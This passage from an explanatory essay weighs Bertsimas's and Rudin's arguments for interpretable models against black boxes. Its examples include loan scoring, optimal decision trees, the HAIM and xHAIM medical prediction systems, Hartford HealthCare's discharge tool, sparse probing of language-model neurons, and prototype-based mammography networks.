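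A large set does not have to contain a simple model, however, and in 2018 Rudin presented the idea as a theory that might hold. She has since tried to prove it, and told AIhub that she and her collaborators now have several results showing that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her keynote to an analytics conference, outlines the reasoning. Two borrowers with identical records can behave differently, perhaps because one loses a job. Complex models tend to fit such accidents in the training data and then predict badly for new people, so analysts simplify them, and a larger share of the simpler models are good.

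Loan default fits this account well, since no model in the Duke comparison got beyond 74%. The argument for simple models is weaker when the inputs nearly determine the answer. For example, a clear photograph of a dog leaves little doubt about what it shows, so noise can't be the reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one.

Rudin's present view, as she told AIhub, is that black boxes are generally fine when mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or when a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. She also said that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models. For decisions such as loans, she would go further than Bertsimas in one respect. He asks who should be responsible when a black box fails, while she suggests a law that would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions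 if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Is there a price?

Rudin and Bertsimas agree on more than their preference for interpretable models. Both think that analysts have underrated simple models because older algorithms trained them badly, and both want to search for the best one directly. Rudin's formula for a good tree is:

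(training errors ÷ all training cases) + λ × (number of leaves)

A tree with two-way splits always has one more leaf than it has splits, so Rudin's formula ranks trees in the same order as Bertsimas and Dunn's once the penalty is rescaled. On the FICO data, where a tree with no splits is wrong about half the time, a λ of 0.01 corresponds to an α of about 0.02.

Their disagreement over accuracy is partly about emphasis. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, whereas *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats it as something to measure. The paper starts from the idea that people usually read a model one piece at a time, such as a coefficient in a linear formula or a split in a tree. It calls each addition an "interpretable step" and a sequence of steps from an empty model to the finished one an "interpretable path". Its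 simplest measure of a model's complexity is the number of steps on the shortest path to it, which for a tree is the number of splits.

The analyst can then find the most accurate model that takes at most one step, at most two, and so on. Plotting error against the number of steps shows how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. If the curve is flat, the simpler models are as accurate as the more complex ones, which is what Rudin expects on data like FICO's. If it is steep, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

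Counting steps misses something, though, as their example of predicting a child's age shows. After rescaling height and weight to a common scale, the best formula is:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The formula's mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for an empty model. A teacher could introduce height first, which cuts the error to 1.13, and then add weight to reach 0.25. Starting with weight instead raises the error to 4.74, far worse than the empty model, and adding height then lowers it to 0.25. Both paths have two steps and end with the same formula. But the first step of the second path implies that heavier children are younger, which is absurd until the reader learns that the comparison is between children of the same height.

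Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a good measure of interpretability should also consider how accurate the model is at the intermediate steps. A user who cares about the first step might even prefer a longer path. For instance, starting with 1.70 × height gives an error of about 0.60, although the coefficient must be corrected later.

Optimizing the finished tree can make its first steps harder to understand. In the earlier example of conditions A and B, the best two-level tree splits on A first, which leaves 50 of the 100 patients misclassified, no better than having no tree. CART's first split, on smoking, reduces the errors to 40. A person reading from the top would make sense of CART's tree sooner, even though it ends up much less accurate. An analyst who wants both final accuracy and clear first steps would have to include the intermediate errors in the objective.

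Bertsimas and Rudin disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Rudin explains that setting her λ to 0.01 means giving up 1% of training accuracy to make the model one term smaller. So she accepts a trade-off between accuracy and size among simple models, and denies only that the best of them must be less accurate than a black box. Bertsimas and colleagues offer a way to check that for each dataset, which seems a better guide than a general presumption on either side.

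### What counts as an optimal tree?

Bertsimas and Rudin disagree more sharply about the word "optimal". Rudin called the results reported for Interpretable AI's trees "not impressive" because CART often matched or beat them. This criticism, the weaker of her two, was too harsh given the evidence now available, since the Delft study confirmed a small lead over CART at equal depth.

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) say in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that earlier researchers claimed to produce optimal trees but failed. Their experiments show this for BinOCT, a method that Verwer and Zhang published in 2019. BinOCT considers only complete trees, in which every branch has the same length. A tree with eight leaves can have 429 shapes, and BinOCT allows only one. On Monk1, a small artificial dataset, BinOCT produced a tree with two useless splits and 91% accuracy, while the new method, OSDT, found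 one with 100%. BinOCT may well have found the best complete tree, but a tree of another shape was better.

Hu and colleagues judged Bertsimas and Dunn's method from the example trees in the 2017 paper instead of running it, because its code was not public. They call those trees "clearly suboptimal" but admit that they could not tell where the problem occurred. The trees are a reason to suspect the method, but much weaker evidence than a test. Hu and colleagues also report that the older methods they did test, BinOCT and CART, often produced optimal or nearly optimal trees.

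The software relies partly on local search, which gives no proof of optimality, and this matters more than the missing code. Bertsimas thus calls trees "optimal" if they are trained by considering the whole tree at once, while Rudin reserves the word for trees that come with a proof. OSDT proves optimality much as a solver does, by ruling out whole groups of trees, but it uses shortcuts designed for trees.

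Specialised search of this kind also casts doubt on Bertsimas's reliance on general-purpose solvers. When Hu and colleagues added a size penalty to BinOCT, it found the same tree as OSDT on Monk1, but it was still running after an hour, while OSDT finished in 3.4 seconds. But OSDT accepts only yes/no features. For credit data, someone must first turn each number into a few thresholds, and the proof covers only trees that use those thresholds.

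For a borrower, a proof of optimality probably matters less than either side implies. If hundreds of trees predict default almost equally well, the provably best one has little practical advantage over the others. Rudin has moved in this direction. INFORMS reports that her group now builds software that lists all the near-optimal trees and lets users choose among them, for example by ruling out trees they consider unfair. Bertsimas and Digalakis's method for stable retraining also chooses among many good trees.

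### A challenge from public policy

Bertsimas and Rudin both assume that people understand a small tree or a scorecard better than a black box. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption on two public-policy problems in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They measured understanding partly by asking people to anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. Participants could understand black boxes as well as interpretable models. More information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse people, much as the visible formula did in the apartment-price experiments.

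Bell and colleagues also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. This supports Rudin's view of accuracy but weakens one of the main reasons she and Bertsimas give for choosing the interpretable model. Their best reply is that a rejected applicant may find a post-hoc explanation as clear as a path through a tree, but only the path lets her verify that the lender has given the real reason.

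## Scans, clinical notes and language models: does the claim hold for deep learning?

The models in the surgery and loan cases use columns a reader can understand, such as age or missed payments, whereas a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin therefore separates raw data, such as pixels and words, from tabular data in her lecture slides at Duke University. But much of what hospitals know about a patient is in scans and written notes. In MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight*, Bertsimas described medicine as "largely multimodal", meaning it relies on several kinds of data at once. When his data include images and text, he uses neural networks.

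### Predicting from scans and notes

Bertsimas and nine co-authors built a framework for such data called HAIM (Holistic AI in Medicine). They tested it on 34,537 samples from 6,485 patients at a Boston hospital (Soenksen, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*). HAIM turns each patient's file into a list of 4,845 numbers, using a different method for each kind of data.

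| Data | How HAIM converts them | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Uses them almost directly | 6 |
| Vital signs, lab tests and procedures | Calculates averages, peaks, slopes and similar summaries | 451 |
| Notes on X-rays, heart ultrasounds and heart rhythm | Runs them through ClinicalBERT, a neural network trained on medical text | 2,304 |
| Chest X-rays | Runs them through a neural network trained on X-rays | 2,084 |

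XGBoost then makes the prediction by combining 200 or 300 trees, each five to eight levels deep. Soenksen and colleagues chose it after trying seven methods, including CART and random forests, because it was fast and consistently more accurate. They did not try optimal trees, but these would have added little readability, because even in a small tree a doctor can't interpret a rule such as "if the 412th text number is above 0.3, predict pneumonia".

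Models that used several sources had higher AUCs than the average single-source model. The gain was 6–22% for diagnosing chest conditions, 8–20% for predicting discharge within 48 hours, and 11–33% for predicting death within 48 hours. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. The average is easy to beat because it includes models that used only the six demographic numbers. X-rays contributed most to the chest diagnoses, so the gain over a good X-ray-only model was probably smaller.

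### Explanations written by a language model

HAIM's successor, xHAIM, adds explanations. Bertsimas directed the research and is the corresponding author of the paper, in which Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, call the original HAIM a "black box". The new system works in four steps:

1. It searches the patient's record for passages relevant to the question. For pneumonia, it looks for words such as "infiltrate" and for passages with a similar meaning.
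2. A large language model summarises those passages.
3. ClinicalBERT, retrained for the task, turns the summaries into numbers, and a model such as XGBoost predicts from them together with the tabular data and vital signs.
4. The language model receives the summaries, the prediction and relevant medical knowledge, and writes an explanation that cites the patient's documents.

xHAIM raised the average AUC over five tasks from 0.799 to 0.903, but nearly all of that gain came from three chest diagnoses for which its inputs may have contained the answer. The correct answers for those diagnoses came from radiologists' notes, so Soenksen and colleagues had withheld such notes from HAIM for these tasks. Petridis and colleagues list radiology reports among xHAIM's inputs, and in one of their examples the explanation for a predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) cites a report that states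 the patient has one. Predicting death or discharge is a fairer test because no note can contain the answer, and there the best versions of xHAIM gained only 0.027 and 0.019.

Bertsimas described the same division of labour in Feijo's *Q&A*, a May 2025 interview for MIT Open Learning: "we use machine learning to make better predictions, but generative AI can explain them". This is post-hoc explanation, the term Petridis and colleagues use. In 2020, Bertsimas and Zhuo faulted LIME and SHAP for not giving an exact view of the whole model, and a language model's account of one patient does not give one either.

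The interview does not mention the earlier criticism. The 2025 paper comes closest to a reconciliation when it contrasts xHAIM with "conventional post-hoc techniques" that assign opaque importance scores to features. xHAIM's explanations cite specific records, so a doctor can check whether the facts are right. That is an advantage over a bar chart of scores, but it doesn't establish that those facts produced the prediction. The language model has no access to how XGBoost combined its numbers. In an example about a patient with a low predicted risk of death, its explanation includes a guess that "the model likely weighed the recent trend of pulmonary improvement".

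In the evaluation, two of the co-authors scored 50 explanations per task from 1 to 5 for accurate citations, factual correctness and overall quality. Citation scores averaged about 4.1 for pleural effusion and 3.7 for death. ChatGPT then scored 1,000 more explanations and gave similar marks. An explanation could score 5 on every measure and still give the wrong reason for the prediction. A simple check would be to give the language model the opposite prediction and see whether it writes an equally convincing explanation. *From principles to practice*, an article on governing clinical AI, warns that a persuasive generated narrative can seem coherent "even when its factual basis is incomplete".

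In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, the philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) distinguish an explanation, which describes why someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. xHAIM's text is better understood as a justification, which a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient may find more useful than an account of XGBoost's calculations. But a family asking why the system made a fatal mistake would need the explanation.

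### The models at Hartford HealthCare

Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, uses models developed by Bertsimas's group to estimate each patient's chances of going home within 24 or 48 hours, moving to intensive care, or dying before discharge. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers have used the models in their daily reviews.

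These inputs are mostly the kind of data for which Bertsimas recommends interpretable models. In an earlier paper on a similar problem, which used 63,432 admissions at another hospital, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and colleagues put "using interpretable analytics" in the title. At Hartford, the team also began with optimal trees. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), an earlier version of the Hartford paper, reports that they switched to XGBoost because it consistently outperformed the trees. They explain its predictions with SHAP, one of the two methods that Bertsimas and Zhuo had criticised three years before.

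This is the clearest evidence against the claim that optimal trees match black boxes, because it comes from Bertsimas's own team, which had strong reasons to solve the problem with trees. When the tree predicted less well, the team chose accuracy over interpretability for a tool that advises doctors about discharge.

The choice may be reasonable for this use. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) describes how staff compare the prediction with the discharge date the doctor expects and, if the two disagree, discuss what might be delaying the discharge. The doctor still decides, which resembles Rudin's exception for black boxes whose output a person can correct. The resemblance is imperfect because a doctor may not learn that a discharge was premature until the patient returns, whereas a radiologist can see at once that software has outlined the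 wrong organ.

The size of the benefit is less clear than the choice of model, because the reported reductions in hospital stays differ. In 2025, Bertsimas told Feijo that the average stay at Hartford Hospital had fallen from 5.67 days to 5, and Na and colleagues reported a reduction of 0.63 days per patient. In a March 2026 lecture, summarised in MIT News' *On algorithms, life, and learning*, he described ways to cut the average from 5.38 days to 4.93. At the shorter average, each bed can serve about six more patients a year, and MIT News attributes more than 5,000 additional stays a year at the main hospital to the reduction.

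A Hartford executive gave Siwicki a lower figure of about 5% across the network. He credited the tool and other changes, such as standardised daily reviews and assigning doctors to particular wards. The figures may cover different hospitals and periods, but none isolates the effect of the predictions or of choosing XGBoost over a tree. Siwicki also reports that Hartford and Bertsimas created H2O, the company that built the tool, so both have a stake in its success.

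### Can a tree do what a neural network does?

Bertsimas has also defended trees with a theoretical argument. Bertsimas, Mazumder and Sobiesk (2018) showed that hyperplane trees can represent the same predictions as standard neural networks. In the simplest case, each neuron switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and a hyperplane split applies the same test. A tree can therefore copy a network with one layer of three neurons by applying each neuron's test in turn. It ends with eight leaves, one for each on/off pattern, and each leaf gives the network's prediction for that pattern.

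The construction still works for the neurons in many modern networks, which pass on their total when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once the tree's splits have determined which first-layer neurons have positive totals, each total in the next layer is again a weighted sum of the original inputs, so another hyperplane split can test it.

A tree that copies a neural network can be very large, because each extra neuron can double the number of leaves. Ten neurons may need 1,024 leaves, and 100 may need about 10³⁰. With only two features, most of the 1,024 leaves would be empty, since ten straight lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. But HAIM's X-rays have 50,176 features (224 by 224 pixels), enough that all the leaves could be needed. A single split could also need a weight for every pixel, so the resulting tree would be as much a black box as the network it copied.

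Knowing that trees and neural networks have equal expressive power also doesn't help us find the right tree. Neural networks learn by adjusting all their weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which works even with billions of weights. A yes/no split gives no such direction, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every patient on the same path. Optimal trees need mixed-integer optimization or local search instead, and neither comes close to handling billions of weights. The equivalence shows that trees are not inherently too simple for images or text, but it gives no reason to expect a readable tree for either.

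### Studying a language model from inside

For language models, Bertsimas has helped study the black box instead of replacing it. He co-authored *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which looks for the neurons that encode particular features of a text, such as whether it is in French. The team recorded the neurons' activity while a model processed many passages, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature from that activity.

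An ordinary probe can use every neuron, so its success reveals little about where the information sits. A sparse probe can use only a small number, k. If a probe with k = 1 detects French almost perfectly, a single neuron carries the information. Choosing the best few neurons out of thousands means making many yes/no decisions, much like the problems Bertsimas solves for decision trees.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack", which Bertsimas co-wrote, examined more than 100 features in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the early layers, neurons often responded to many unrelated things, and the models used combinations of these neurons to represent features such as particular word pairs. The middle layers contained more specialised neurons, including one that responded to French text. Larger models used fewer neurons to represent a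 feature on average, though this varied by feature.

Unlike xHAIM's explanations, sparse probing measures what happens inside the model, but it reveals only fragments of the computation. Knowing that one neuron detects French doesn't explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, and a neuron can correlate with a feature that the model doesn't use. Nobody has a small decision tree that writes fluent text, so Bertsimas has no interpretable alternative to recommend for language models.

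### Neural networks for tabular data

Deep learning has also become a stronger competitor on tabular data, where Bertsimas's case should be strongest. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It uses the known cases in a new table to predict the unknown ones, without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it performed better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

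*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark updated as new methods appear, reports more mixed results. Boosted trees remained strong, but pretrained neural networks such as TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets. Other neural networks caught up with the trees when they had enough computing time and the researchers combined several of them.

Neither study tested optimal trees, but both raise the standard that an interpretable model has to meet. Bertsimas used XGBoost as his comparison in 2020, but matching it no longer means matching the best black box. A simple model may still do as well on noisy problems, which Rudin told AIhub include many in healthcare. An average lead across dozens of datasets doesn't rule this out, because it can come mainly from the less noisy ones. A hospital would have to compare the models on its own patients, as the Hartford team did.

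### Should proven accuracy come first?

Some critics would choose the more accurate model even if nobody can understand it. In a 2020 Twitter post, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, imagined a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. His example leaves out the option Bertsimas and Rudin defend, an interpretable model with a similar cure rate. Rudin's proposed law would still allow the AI surgeon if no such model existed.

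The philosopher Alex London made the argument more fully in 2019. Hatherley and colleagues recount his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, so unless other benefits outweigh that risk, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". This challenges Bertsimas's moral claim that people should get a model they can follow even if it is somewhat less accurate.

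Hatherley and colleagues reply that accurate predictions help patients only if doctors act on them. In an invented example, 100 patients have a dangerous condition that doctors would otherwise miss. A black box flags 90 of them, but doctors act on only 70% of its warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. A decision tree flags 80, doctors act on 85% of its warnings, and 68 patients get treatment. Research on "algorithm aversion" partly supports this argument, since experts often reject advice from software, particularly when it seems opaque to them. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always preferring accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice.

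Their argument shows that a less accurate model could save more lives, but whether it does depends on how doctors behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a simple formula were no more likely to follow it. At Hartford, clinicians adopted a black box, and Siwicki reports that use improved after the hospital moved the tool from a separate website into its patient-record system. For those clinicians, the inconvenience of a separate website seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity.

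London's comparison with aspirin also sets a high standard for black boxes, because doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain. A high AUC is weaker evidence, since it measures how well a model predicts, not whether patients get healthier. To apply his argument consistently, researchers would have to run trials that measure outcomes, and they could test interpretable models in the same trials. The Hartford tool is easier to defend by London's standard than by Bertsimas's, because the evidence for it is shorter stays, not anyone's ability to follow the model.

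### Neural networks that show their reasons

Rudin rejects the assumption that a neural network has to be a black box. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that her team had set out to turn image networks into "glass boxes" that let doctors see how they reach their results. At the time, US regulators had authorised at least 581 medical AI models, nearly 400 of them for radiology. Her laboratory also builds interpretable networks for brain and heart signals, according to SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024).

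One of her team's methods trains a network to select small patches of training images as typical examples. The network then compares parts of a new image with these patches and adds up points for each resemblance. In 2021, Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, adapted this method to classify breast lumps on mammograms. Their network classifies the edge of a lump as smooth, blurred or spiky, shows the earlier cases that the lump resembles, and uses this classification to estimate whether the lump is malignant. They found it at least as accurate as comparable black-box networks.

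A doctor can dispute such a comparison. For example, a radiologist who sees that the network has matched a smooth edge to a spiky one knows what went wrong. The usual alternative is to highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a black box. Hatherley and colleagues note that this gives a doctor who disagrees with the prediction little reason to accept it.

In a later mammography study, an interpretable model performed worse than a black box. Mirai, a black-box network from MIT, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues, again including Rudin, built a simpler version called AsymMirai, which bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts and shows where they are. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. AsymMirai captured much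 of what Mirai detects, but a screening programme would have to decide whether seeing the basis for a prediction is worth a loss of 0.05 in AUC.

These networks are also only partly interpretable. A reader can see which patches the network compared and how many points each resemblance added. But the network computes the resemblance from thousands of internal numbers, so nobody can follow why it rates two patches as similar. Doctors can check much more in these networks than in HAIM, but less than in a five-leaf tree.
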